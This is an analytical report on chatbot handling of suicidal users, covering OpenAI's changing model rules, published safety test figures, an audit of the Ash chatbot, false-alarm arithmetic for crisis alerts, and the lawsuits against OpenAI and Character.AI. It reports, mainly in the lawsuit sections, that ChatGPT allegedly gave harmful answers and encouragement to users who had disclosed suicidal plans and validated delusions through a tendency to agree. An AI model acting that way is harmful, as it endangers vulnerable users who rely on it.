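The 2022 guidelines are narrower than the family's reading of them as a ban on any discussion of suicide. Under them, the assistant should refuse when a user requests inappropriate content, which in the self-harm category means content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. A request for instructions would probably qualify. A user who says they feel suicidal isn't requesting such content, and the guidelines don't cover how to answer them. OpenAI also says it has trained its models since early 2023 to respond to such users with support. If that is right, flat refusal had stopped being the standard response to these users more than a year before the rules that supposedly ended it.

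As the family says, OpenAI's May 2024 guidelines introduced an instruction to stay in the conversation. But in their press note, the lawyers call this the primary directive and the ban on encouraging self-harm a secondary one, which reverses the order in the document. OpenAI listed the ban among its rules and the instruction to stay among its defaults, which have less authority. The document also includes a sample request for suicide methods, and the approved reply is a refusal.

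The timing also makes it hard to blame the May 2024 text for how GPT-4o behaved at launch. OpenAI published it five days before releasing the model, and said it intended to use the text in training. The text could have shaped later updates to GPT-4o, including the version Adam used, but OpenAI hasn't said which rules it used for which update.

The family alleges that in February 2025 OpenAI took self-harm off its list of disallowed content and moved it to a section that merely urged care. OpenAI did move the ban, which had been next to the rules on weapons, to a section headed "Take extra care in risky situations". But the ban was still worded as a flat prohibition, and OpenAI gave it the same level of authority as the copyright rule that the family contrasts it with. The instruction never to quit the conversation had a lower level of authority. The list of disallowed content also still covered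 detailed steps for activities that could harm people, which might include suicide instructions.

The complaint alleges that the rushed rules of 2024 forbade ChatGPT to ask users about their intent. This claim is better supported, but the date is wrong. The 2024 section on good intentions contains no such ban, and another default was to ask when a request was unclear. The ban appears in the February 2025 version, in a section on illicit behaviour. It doesn't mention suicide, but a model could easily have applied it to conversations about suicide. This would be a serious mistake, because asking openly about suicidal thoughts is normal clinical practice and can reveal a risk that wasn't apparent from the first message.

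The replies that the Raines quote broke every published version of OpenAI's written rules. This weakens the claim that OpenAI told ChatGPT to behave as it did, but the rules may still have contributed, because rules can forbid an outcome and still make it more likely. An instruction to keep talking exposes the user to more replies, each with some chance of being harmful. The rules of 2024 and early 2025 also said much more about how to be supportive than about what to withhold later from someone who had disclosed a plan. The family says the result was a routine of acknowledging the emotion, reassuring the user and continuing the conversation, which they see in ChatGPT's worst replies. The February rules told the model not to normalise harmful behaviour, but a model that had learned the warm tone better than its limits could still produce such replies.

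As evidence that the February change had an effect, the lawyers' press note says that Adam went from a few dozen messages a day in January to 300 a day in April, and that the share containing self-harm language rose from 1.6% to 17%. The timing fits their theory, but the same rise could have occurred if his condition had worsened for other reasons. OpenAI also says the rulebook usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models, so a rule published in February might not have reached ChatGPT until spring. The complaint also alleges, "on information and belief", that internal data showed a sharp rise in crisis conversations after May 2024. That phrase means the lawyers believe the claim but don't yet have proof.

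Safety also declined over several turns in models from Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and DeepSeek, which is a stronger reason to doubt that OpenAI's rules were the main cause. The rules might explain why ChatGPT did worse than it could have, but they can't explain why other companies' models have the same weakness.

OpenAI denies the motive that the family alleges, saying it doesn't aim to hold people's attention. In its rulebook, it commits to not optimising replies for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. It says it generally has few absolute rules because each one limits what people can discuss, so it keeps them for cases such as direct physical harm. Under its mental health rules, the model should help users feel heard and guide them towards further help, which agrees with the clinical case against flat refusals. Internal messages from the spring of 2024 would be better evidence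 of why OpenAI made the change than these public reasons, and they may come out in the lawsuit.

The family wants the old refusal back. It cites a September 2025 open letter in which clinicians recommended that, whenever a user expresses suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT say that it is not human and can't give the support the user needs, and direct them to someone they trust or to 988. ChatGPT could give that message and still continue the conversation, as long as it withheld anything dangerous afterwards, so the family's demand conflicts less with OpenAI's rule than it seems to.

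OpenAI kept the instruction to stay word for word in the version of 27 October 2025, published five days after the date the lawyers had announced for the amended complaint. It presented its changes that month as building on its existing principles. The principles for teenagers that it added in December go further by telling its models to put a teenager's safety first, even when that conflicts with other goals.

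## What companies measured in real use and what they changed

A company that runs a chatbot can study real conversations, while outside researchers have to write or simulate them. OpenAI has published estimates from ChatGPT, and the company behind Ash has had clinicians review some of its users' conversations. Unlike complaints and simulations, these figures describe ordinary use, but each company chose what to count and what to publish.

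### How many people say they are suicidal

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* puts this at 1.2 million people a week, based on roughly 800 million weekly users. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, so the same rate would give over 1.35 million.

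To make the estimate, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like, reviewed its definitions with outside experts, and measured how often the signs appeared in real conversations. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. This category is broader than the first because it includes hints and passing thoughts.

OpenAI calls the analysis initial and warns that small differences in method can change the numbers significantly. If its system wrongly counted one in every 1,000 users who had shown no explicit signs, those mistakes would amount to about 0.10% of all users, or two-thirds of the reported figure. Missed cases would make the estimate too low. OpenAI published neither error rate with the estimate, so the true number could be well above or below 1.2 million.

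### How many conversations still go wrong

OpenAI also tested its updated GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. An automated grader found that the model behaved as OpenAI wanted 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. If the remaining 9% applied to one conversation from each of the 1.2 million people, the number handled badly would be

1,200,000 × 0.09 = 108,000 a week.

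That figure is probably too high for ordinary use, because OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to produce bad replies. A reply can also fall short of OpenAI's standard without being dangerous, for example by expressing concern but not suggesting any help. On the other hand, the calculation includes only one conversation per person each week.

OpenAI reported that in real traffic, the rate of replies that don't fully meet its standard fell by 65%. This is better evidence about ordinary use, but readers can't convert it to a number of people without the starting rate. If 10% of these conversations had fallen short before, 3.5% would now, or about 42,000 a week. If 1% had, the number would be about 4,200. OpenAI needed an estimate of the starting rate to calculate the reduction, but it didn't publish that estimate.

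The October results also differ in their baselines and judges.

| Result for suicide and self-harm | Compared with | Conversations | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% fewer substandard replies | GPT-5 of August 2025 | Real traffic | OpenAI's own estimate |
| 91% compliant, up from 77% | Previous GPT-5 | Over 1,000 difficult cases | Automated grader |
| 52% fewer undesired answers | GPT-4o | Difficult cases, 630 in the sample | Clinicians working with OpenAI |
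| Over 95% reliable | No earlier figure given | Long conversations chosen as likely to fail | Not stated |

The clinicians' comparison is the most relevant to the 2025 lawsuits because it is the only one that uses GPT-4o, the model in those cases. However, OpenAI recruited the clinicians, and they often disagreed about individual replies. The August version of GPT-5 may have been an easy baseline, since the Center for Countering Digital Hate had found that GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o on the center's prompts.

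One of the October gains was not repeated in a second test. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety document, compares the August and October versions of ChatGPT's default model. The share of replies that broke no rule rose from 87.4% to 93.3% in conversations about an intention to self-harm, and from 80.5% to 89.0% for requests for self-harm instructions.

Two weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gave new scores for the same two versions. The gain on instructions was just as large, from 85.8% to 94.3%, but both versions scored 89.3% on stated intention. OpenAI described the November test set as new and more challenging, which may account for the different result. A model's apparent progress in answering people who state their intention can depend on which difficult conversations the company picks for the test.

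According to the same card, OpenAI gives a new model to some users before launch and compares the results, but bad replies in sensitive conversations are so rare that a small trial catches few of them. GPT-5.1 Instant did about as well as the October model on suicide and self-harm in this comparison, with low statistical confidence. The difficult test sets show clearer differences, but they consist mostly of very long conversations in which an older model has already given bad replies.

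### Clinicians read a sample of real conversations

The audit by Stamatis and colleagues examined conversations with Ash, Slingshot AI's mental health chatbot. Ash has two safeguards that work separately. The first is the model itself, which Slingshot AI trained partly on de-identified psychotherapy data and which is meant to recognise risk and give crisis resources such as 988. The second is a classifier that reads the user's messages. Its fast first stage flags any possible risk, and a slower language model then checks the flag. If it confirms a suicide risk, the app shows a crisis banner and monitors Ash's replies more closely for up to five turns.

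The researchers randomly sampled 20,000 conversations from users who had agreed to share data for research. They ran a language model on each conversation four times to check for suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Two psychologists then reviewed the conversations that the model had flagged but the classifier had missed, and a third settled disagreements.

| Stage of the audit | September 2025 | December 2025 |
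|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the sample | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Judge flagged a possible risk | 576 | 224 |
| Classifier had also detected it | 300 | 156 |
| Clinicians reviewed the rest | 276 | 68 |
| Clinicians confirmed a risk | 45 | 35 |
| User received no crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

The number of flags fell mainly because the researchers changed the rule. In September, one flag from four readings sent a conversation for review, but this created more work than the clinicians could sustain. In December, it took three flags. The December rule would have flagged 258 conversations in September.

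All three failures concerned self-injury without suicidal intent. In one, the user's meaning was ambiguous. In another, Ash persuaded the user to promise to contact someone but didn't give a hotline. In the third, Ash calmed the user but didn't offer resources, though the user had received them a week earlier and received them again three days later.

Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38%, or three of the 800 flagged conversations. That total includes 264 conversations in which clinicians found no risk, out of the 344 they reviewed, so the figure understates the failure rate for risky conversations. Among the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier had missed, the rate was 3.75%. If every case the classifier detected was genuine, the rate for all 536 risky conversations was about 0.6%.

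On the same assumption, the classifier missed about 15% of the risky conversations, and the model gave crisis resources in nearly all of those. One user had explained a private code for their level of risk and later wrote only in that code. The classifier wasn't triggered, but the model interpreted the code correctly and gave crisis resources. This is good evidence for having two safeguards that analyze the conversation in different ways.

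To check for cases the judge had missed, clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing any automated labels. Six involved suicidal thoughts or self-injury, and Ash gave crisis resources in all six. The researchers conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.5% of conversations contain a missed risk. But that figure covers all conversations, and 99% of those sampled involved no risk. Among people at risk, six successes can't rule out a failure rate as high as 39%, because a service that failed that often would still respond correctly six times in a row about 5% of the time.

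A more serious limitation is that the audit counted a conversation as a success if the user received crisis resources, so a response that also included harmful content would have passed. The result is strong evidence about whether Ash notices risk, but it provides very little evidence about whether Ash also gives harmful replies.

Slingshot AI employed four of the six authors and helped fund the research of a fifth. The transcripts are private, so outsiders can't check the labels. Users who agree to share data may also differ from those who don't. But the researchers counted all three borderline cases against the company's product and published enough detail for readers to recalculate the rates.

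### What OpenAI changed in 2025

OpenAI's plan of 2 September 2025 allowed 120 days for improvements, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). By then ChatGPT was starting to switch some sensitive conversations to reasoning models such as GPT-5-thinking.

The November test scores suggest that this switch helped, provided the system noticed the distress. On difficult requests for self-harm instructions, 14.2% of the August default model's replies broke OpenAI's rules, compared with 2.1% of GPT-5-thinking's. The later move to the updated GPT-5 Instant may have made conversations about suicide slightly less safe, since 5.7% of its replies to the same requests broke the rules. But GPT-5 Instant did far better with users who showed signs of delusions or mania, scoring 94.4% to GPT-5-thinking's 46.6%.

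OpenAI hasn't separated the effect of switching models from the effect of retraining them. The 65% improvement in real traffic followed both changes, along with other new safeguards.

OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025. They work only after a teenager agrees to link accounts with a parent, who can then receive alerts, turn off ChatGPT's memory and set hours when the service is unavailable. OpenAI also said it was building a system to estimate users' ages and would give the under-18 version to anyone whose age it was unsure about. In its February 2026 update, OpenAI reported "encouraging engagement from families" but gave no figures for uptake and did not say whether the alerts reached the right parents in time.

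Character.AI went further and announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November, starting with a daily limit of two hours. The ban ends a teenager's exposure to these chats without relying on a safeguard to work at every turn, but only if the company correctly identifies the user as a teenager. It also takes the service away from teenagers who came to no harm.

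### Trusted contacts and safety summaries

On 7 May 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact, which can alert a person an adult user has named. Either the user or the contact can end the arrangement later. Before any alert goes out, ChatGPT encourages the user to reach out to the contact and suggests ways to start the conversation.

OpenAI launched the feature without any figures on its effect. Its reach depends on how many people sign up before a crisis, and those who need it most may be the least likely to sign up. In a survey by Ajmani and colleagues, some respondents had turned to a chatbot because they feared being a burden to others.

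Safety summaries, the notes that carry earlier signs of risk into later chats, followed a week later. In OpenAI's tests of suicide and self-harm cases, the May updates improved "safe-response performance" by 50% within long conversations. Across separate conversations, they improved it by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model.

OpenAI gave no starting or final rates. If the share of safe replies rose by 50%, it was at most two-thirds before, because a higher starting rate would have ended above 100%. A 39% rise likewise means a starting rate of at most 72%. A rise from 40% to 60% would also be a 50% improvement, and would leave four replies in ten unsafe. If OpenAI meant percentage points, the maximum possible starting rates would be lower.

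These tests used deliberately difficult cases in which an earlier message changed the meaning of a later one, so the results don't show how often ChatGPT fails in general. They imply that ChatGPT failed at least a third of these tests until May 2026, more than a year after Adam Raine's death, unless OpenAI meant that failures had fallen by half.

OpenAI also scored the notes in more than 4,000 evaluations. The notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate note could misstate a real disclosure or lead ChatGPT to wrongly treat someone as suicidal in later chats. In ordinary conversations, users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the notes.

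### Newer models do not always score higher

Since early 2026 OpenAI has also tested its models on long simulated conversations in which another model plays a persistent user and adapts to each reply. The table gives the share of the chatbot's messages that broke no rule in conversations about self-harm. It combines results from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). The Instant models reply quickly, and the Thinking models reason before replying.

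| Version | Instant model | Thinking model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 84.2% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.6% | 95.5% |
| GPT-5.3 | 92.4% | No model in the test |
| GPT-5.4 | No such model | 97.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.3% | 93.7% |

Both GPT-5.5 models did better than their GPT-5.1 counterparts but worse than at least one version in between. OpenAI considers GPT-5.5 Instant largely comparable to GPT-5.3 Instant and saw no increase in undesirable self-harm replies when it tested the model with real users. That is reassuring about the change from GPT-5.3 Instant, but not about the drop from GPT-5.2 Instant.

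These scores are also per message, and the chance of at least one failure rises with each reply in a conversation. At GPT-5.5 Instant's failure rate of 8.7%, about 60% of ten-reply conversations would contain at least one failure if failures were independent, and fewer would if failures were concentrated in certain conversations. OpenAI also ran these tests without the classifiers and other safeguards around the model.

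In April 2026 OpenAI tried another way to predict how a model would behave in ordinary use. It took recent de-identified conversations, had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each, and automatically labelled the results. This avoids invented users, but OpenAI says it is experimental and sometimes has significant biases. It also tests only one reply per conversation, and an older model wrote the earlier replies.

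OpenAI changed its tests again in later cards. In August 2026 it added dedicated tests for users under 18 to its card for an updated GPT-5.6. It ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings because, it says, those settings account for the vast majority of use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, includes tests on conversations in which no single message reveals the user's intention. GPT-6 Astra improved on these tests, and it did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on self-harm tests for teenagers. But OpenAI warns that scores from earlier cards generally aren't comparable with the new ones, so the card can't show whether Astra has regained the level of GPT-5.2.

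### Anthropic's tests and its system prompt

Anthropic published its own results in December 2025, measured without the system prompt that Claude normally receives.

| Model | Single message, clear risk | Whole conversation | Taking over a troubled conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

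The percentages give the share of appropriate responses. Opus 4.1 was nearly perfect on single messages but failed in almost half of the multi-turn scenarios. However, the multi-turn test is stricter. It also penalises a model for refusing too much or pressing crisis resources on the user, so a failure there isn't necessarily a harmful answer.

For the last column, Anthropic used real conversations that users had shared through its feedback button. The tested model had to continue conversations in which an older Claude model had sometimes responded badly. Opus 4.1 changed direction only about a third of the time, while Opus 4.5 usually did. Training can therefore make a model much better at recovering from a bad start.

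Anthropic didn't publish comparable figures for Claude's crisis banner, such as how many people at risk the classifier that triggers it misses or how many users follow its links.

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were worse in some respects than its earlier models at discussing suicide and self-harm, and that changes to the system prompt on claude.ai had largely fixed this. Later that year it found that Mythos 5.1 gave somewhat more undesirable replies to single harmful requests of all kinds, and the system prompt again improved the results. A company can change a system prompt much faster than it can retrain a model. But the prompt on claude.ai doesn't protect people who use the same model through another company's app, unless that company writes similar instructions.

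### Why most alerts could be false alarms

Contacting a parent or the police is harder than improving a reply, because the service first has to identify the right person. False alarms are as much of a problem here as with single messages. Their number depends on the detector's sensitivity (the share of people at risk whom it flags) and specificity (the share of everyone else whom it does not flag).

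Suppose both are 99% and that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Among a million users, 1,500 show the signs and the detector flags 1,485 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 998,500, which is 9,985 people. The share of alerts that are right is

1,485 / (1,485 + 9,985) ≈ 13%.

The next table keeps sensitivity at 99%, applies the calculation to 900 million weekly users and changes only the specificity.

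| Specificity | Alerts that are right | False alerts per week |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 13% | 9 million |
| 99.9% | 60% | 900,000 |
| 99.99% | 94% | 90,000 |

The judge in the Ash audit had this problem in practice. In the 600 conversations that clinicians read blind, it flagged all six risky ones and passed over 99.2% of the rest, yet only six of its 11 alerts were correct. Ash's users were also more likely to be at risk. If only 0.15% of conversations had involved a risk, about 15% of the judge's alerts would have been correct.

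Human reviewers can remove many of the false alarms, but reading every alert would take thousands of people. A detector with 99% specificity would produce about 10 million alerts a week on ChatGPT, and reviewing them at five minutes each would take more than 20,000 people working full time. Even at 99.99% specificity, it would take about 3,000, because there would be 1.3 million correct alerts alone. OpenAI describes the team behind Trusted Contact as small, so either few users have signed up, or the system sends reviewers only a small fraction of the cases in which users state a plan or intention, or both.

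How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what follows an alert. When 13% of alerts are correct, nearly seven are false for each correct one, so acting on all of them makes sense only if a correct alert does about seven times as much good as a false one does harm. Showing a hotline banner easily meets that standard. Asking a parent to check on their child may well meet it, though the message can expose a private conversation, and some teenagers aren't safe with the parent who receives it.

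Sending police to someone's home is much harder to justify on such evidence. A false alarm could frighten or endanger someone who was writing fiction or asking about a friend, and fear of a visit could stop others from disclosing anything. Even when an alert is correct, the person has shown explicit signs of risk but may not attempt suicide that night. These concerns support OpenAI's decision, announced in August 2025, not to refer self-harm cases to the police, at least when the evidence is an automated flag. The case for that decision is weaker when a reviewer has read a detailed and imminent plan. Some states have since begun to set their own legal duties.

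Repeated signs can make an alert much more reliable. If a second, equally accurate detector made its mistakes independently, a person flagged by both would have about a 94% chance of being a genuine case. In practice the mistakes would overlap, since a novelist writing about suicide might set off both detectors every evening. A rising number of flags over several months, like the one the Raines allege, would still be far stronger evidence than a single high score.

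## The families' lawsuits and where they stand

The families' lawyers argue that a chatbot is a defective product if it repeatedly detects warning signs over months and keeps responding as before, and that the company behind it is liable for the harm. Most of their claims come from product liability law, which developed around products like cars and water heaters.

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case against Character.AI continue, but the parties settled before trial. Many of the suits against OpenAI are now in one coordinated proceeding in San Francisco. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no ruling in that proceeding on whether the complaints are legally sound, no choice of test cases and no trial date.

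### What the families must prove

The suits against OpenAI make nearly identical claims. The plaintiffs' lawyers listed the claims in each case in a November 2025 memorandum, which accompanies the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026). The table shows roughly what California law requires for each claim.

| Claim | What the plaintiff must show |
|---|---|
| Design defect | The product's design was unsafe, and it was a substantial factor in the harm |
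| Failure to warn | The company knew or could have known of a risk that ordinary users would miss, gave no adequate warning, and so contributed to the harm |
| Negligence | The company owed a duty of care, and its carelessness in designing the product or warning about it was a substantial factor in the harm |
| Wrongful death | A wrongful act caused the death, and close relatives suffered a loss of their own |
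| Survival claim | The person who died could have sued, so the estate can sue instead |
| Unfair competition | The company used an unlawful, unfair or deceptive practice that cost the plaintiff money or property |

A design defect claim doesn't require proof that the company was careless. California has two tests for a defective design. Under one, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the other, the plaintiff shows that the design caused harm, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A jury applying the second test would consider whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost.

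The second test suits mixed responses well, because the crisis message is evidence that a safer design was feasible. The argument is that if ChatGPT could detect the danger well enough to give Adam Raine a hotline number, it could also have withheld the harmful answers. The Raines also cite the messages that a classifier flagged and ChatGPT's refusals on copyright grounds. OpenAI could reply that refusing has drawbacks, but that would justify only keeping the conversation open, not giving the harmful answers.

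The crisis messages help both sides in a negligence claim. They show that OpenAI foresaw that some users would be in danger, which supports a duty to protect them. They also show that the company took precautions, and a jury might consider more than 100 referrals reasonable care. Much may then depend on when OpenAI learned that its precautions could fail in long conversations. It said so publicly in August 2025, four months after Adam died, so his parents need internal records or other evidence that it knew earlier.

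The crisis messages help OpenAI less against a failure-to-warn claim. Users who see a hotline number may learn that they could be in danger from their own thoughts, but neither they nor their parents learn from it that the chatbot might later give harmful answers. The families must still show that a proper warning would have changed what happened. This is easier to argue for a child whose parents could have taken the service away than for an adult like Zane Shamblin.

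Causation is hard to prove in all of the death cases. The chatbot's design must have been a substantial factor in the death, but it doesn't have to be the only cause, so Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts don't defeat his parents' claim. A design that made no difference to the outcome doesn't meet that test, so the jury would have to decide what would probably have happened if the chatbot had replied safely.

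### The claim that ChatGPT aided a suicide

Section 401 of California's Penal Code makes it a felony to deliberately aid, advise or encourage another person's suicide. Four of the suits filed in November 2025 allege that OpenAI broke this law. They concern the deaths of Shamblin, Amaurie Lacey, Joshua Enneking and Joe Ceccanti.

The families rely on a civil rule called negligence per se, which doesn't require a criminal conviction. Under this rule, a court presumes that a defendant who broke a safety law was negligent if the violation caused the harm, the law exists to prevent that kind of harm, and the victim is someone it protects. Cases involving people at risk of suicide plainly meet the last two conditions, so most of the dispute is likely to be about whether OpenAI broke the law.

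The main obstacle is the word "deliberately" in section 401. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeals court rejected a suit by parents who blamed a rock musician's recordings for their son's suicide. The court read section 401 as requiring active and intentional participation in the events leading to the death. A chatbot that answers one person's questions for months comes much closer to participating than a record sold to the public.

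Intention is harder to prove. A classifier score shows that software labelled a message as dangerous, but not that anyone at OpenAI read it and chose to let the conversation continue. The families can argue that the company deliberately designed ChatGPT to keep talking, but that is different from deciding to encourage suicide, which OpenAI's written rules forbade. The allegation would be much stronger if internal documents showed that employees knew ChatGPT was giving harmful answers to people who had disclosed a plan, and left it running unchanged.

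Shamblin's parents also allege a violation of the state's involuntary manslaughter law. This may avoid the problem of intent, because that crime can consist of reckless disregard for life without any wish to kill. But the parents would still have to persuade a court that OpenAI killed someone who died by suicide.

### The Character.AI ruling and settlement

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer. The defendants were Character Technologies (which runs Character.AI), its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. Her lawyers describe the case as the first wrongful-death suit against an AI company.

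The *Order* (2025) from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on the defendants' requests to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would support a valid claim. The order therefore contains no finding that Character.AI caused Sewell's death.

The companies argued that Character.AI was a service, not a product. Courts generally don't treat ideas and words as products, and earlier judges had rejected product liability claims over violent video games for that reason. But in 2022 a Florida trial court treated the Lyft app as a product in a case where the plaintiff said the app had distracted a driver. Judge Anne Conway similarly ruled that Character.AI was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it.

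Garcia objected to what the characters said about suicide and to the app's design, including the lack of age checks and reporting tools, the characters' human mannerisms, and users' inability to exclude indecent content. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

A mixed response is harder to classify as either expression or design. The harmful answer consists of words, so a claim about it seems to concern expression, but the system that let the answer through after detecting a risk is part of the design. Families suing over ChatGPT will therefore want to focus more on what the service did after it detected a risk than on how shocking its replies were. Conway's reasoning would help them, but other judges may think it lets almost any complaint about content become a complaint about design.

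The ruling on negligence may matter just as much. Under Florida law, a defendant usually has no duty to prevent another person's suicide unless it has taken custody of that person, as a hospital does. Conway said Garcia had cited no authority for extending that exception to a company's control over an app. She still found that the defendants had a duty, because they had released a product that created a foreseeable risk and were in a position to control it.

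Defence lawyers argued in a brief that, to support her failure-to-warn claim, Garcia should have alleged that she habitually read warnings or monitored her son's technology. Judge Conway didn't require this and found it enough that Garcia said she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the dangers.

Garcia also kept her claims against Google, which she accused of supplying part of the technology and knowingly assisting Character Technologies. Conway dismissed only her claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the alleged conduct was directed at Sewell, and his mother wasn't present. The judge declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

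The ruling has limited force in the suits against OpenAI. It comes from one trial judge applying Florida law, so California judges may find it persuasive but don't have to follow it. The negligence per se claim Conway allowed also relied on a law about sexual conduct towards children online, so it gives little guidance on aiding suicide. Law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, expected the decision to lead to more suits but warned that early victories like this one might give plaintiffs false hope.

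Garcia's settlement ended the chance of a verdict or an appeal that could have clarified the law. According to ABC 17 News, a filing of 7 January 2026 showed that she had settled with Google, Character.AI and its founders, and the defendants also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not immediately available. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) described Garcia's settlement as an agreement "in principle". The court dismissed her suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

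The agreement shows that a family can obtain a settlement once a case survives a motion to dismiss, so both sides in the OpenAI cases have reason to care about the first rulings there. It isn't an admission that the claims were right, because companies settle for many reasons, including cost and publicity.

### The first eight suits against OpenAI

The Raines filed the first of these suits in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. The Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law, which had both represented Garcia, filed seven more on 6 November. Tech Justice Law had helped file the Raine case but later left it to the law firm Edelson.

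| Case | User's age | Harm alleged in the memorandum | Aiding-suicide claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raine | 16 | Death | No |
| Lacey | 17 | Death | Yes |
| Shamblin | 23 | Death | Yes, plus manslaughter |
| Enneking | 26 | Death | Yes |
| Fox (for Joe Ceccanti) | 48 | Death | Yes |
| Irwin | 30 | Delusions and suicidal thoughts | No |
| Madden | 32 | Delusions and suicidal thoughts | No |
| Brooks | 48 | Delusions | No |

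All eight lawsuits concern GPT-4o. The plaintiffs blame many of the same features, including its memory for personal details, humanlike manner, tendency to agree and constant availability. They say OpenAI chose these features and released the product without reasonable safety testing.

The lawyers wrote the memorandum to persuade a court to group the cases, and it makes them look more alike than they are. They say that ChatGPT caused "AI-related delusional disorder" in every user, including Adam Raine, although his parents' complaint is mainly about practical information, encouragement and isolation from his family. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) rightly calls the memorandum a partisan presentation. The differences between the cases will matter at trial. According to the memorandum, Allan Brooks suffered delusions but not suicidal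 thoughts, so a finding about ChatGPT's suicide safeguards might not help his case much.

### One proceeding for the California cases

California lets one judge manage similar suits from different counties. Each family keeps its own case, unlike in a class action, and the cases can still go to trial separately. The judge can rule once on legal disputes the cases share, and the lawyers don't have to question the same OpenAI employees for every family. The plaintiffs' lawyers estimated that preparing the first eight cases would require questioning at least 20 corporate witnesses, 15 experts and 25 other people.

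OpenAI supported the request, while the Raines and First County Bank opposed it. The bank represents the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Fortune (2026) reported that Edelson represents both the Raines and Adams's heirs.

The order doesn't give their reasons, but delay is a likely one. The Raine case was more than two months older than the others, and coordination would tie it to suits that had barely begun. OpenAI had more to gain, because it could make its legal arguments once and avoid an early trial in the best-known case. But it also risked a single unfavourable ruling affecting every family's suit.

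Judge Stephen Murphy heard the request on 30 January 2026 and granted it in an order dated 3 February. The order paused the cases until a coordination trial judge took over, and barred further challenges to the complaints in the meantime. Lawyers still had to discuss in good faith any unresolved requests for evidence.

Murphy combined twelve cases, according to the San Francisco Superior Court's list: five from Los Angeles, five from San Francisco, and one each from San Diego and Alameda counties. They are the eight in the table plus First County Bank, DeCruise, Jacquez and Gray. Press reports disagree on the number. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) gives thirteen, perhaps because the plaintiffs had also listed a case called Knowlton, which Murphy left out because he had no information that the lawyers had given proper notice of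 it. Mealey's *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (2026) reported an initial batch of ten in March. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) gives the right total but calls all twelve wrongful-death suits, although Irwin, Madden and Brooks are suing over their own injuries.

In June a Canadian mother sued OpenAI in California over her daughter's suicide, according to Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*. In July a man with bipolar disorder filed suit in San Francisco, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the manic thinking that preceded his suicide attempt, as Carroll (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt*.

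At a hearing on 24 July, plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge that the number of suits could soon rise from about two dozen to 50 or more. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reported that the judge had begun to plan litigation that could last for years. The lawyers benefit from making the litigation look large, but the number of suits had already doubled since February.

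On 14 October, Tech Justice Law and other lawyers filed four more suits in San Francisco (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The plaintiffs are Mariah Hill, Garrett Works, James Gates and the family of Mathias Habib. Tech Justice Law says Hill and Works are recovering from psychosis that ChatGPT caused. The allegations in its announcement, which covers every case except Gates's, include manslaughter, deliberate encouragement of suicide and invasion of privacy. The group expects the new suits to join the coordinated proceeding. Eight states sued OpenAI separately on the same day.

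In a proceeding this large, judges often pick a few representative cases to try first. The verdicts don't bind the other families, but they help both sides estimate what the remaining cases are worth. The choice could matter a great deal here, because a trial about a 16-year-old who stated his intent and received crisis messages would test the safeguards directly, while one about an adult's delusions might barely involve them.

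### Two cases in federal court

Adams's estate is suing in state court. Emily Lyons, who administers the estate of Adams's son, Soelberg, sued OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco in December 2025. Her complaint uses the consumer-expectations test, arguing that a reasonable person wouldn't expect a chatbot to validate paranoid delusions.

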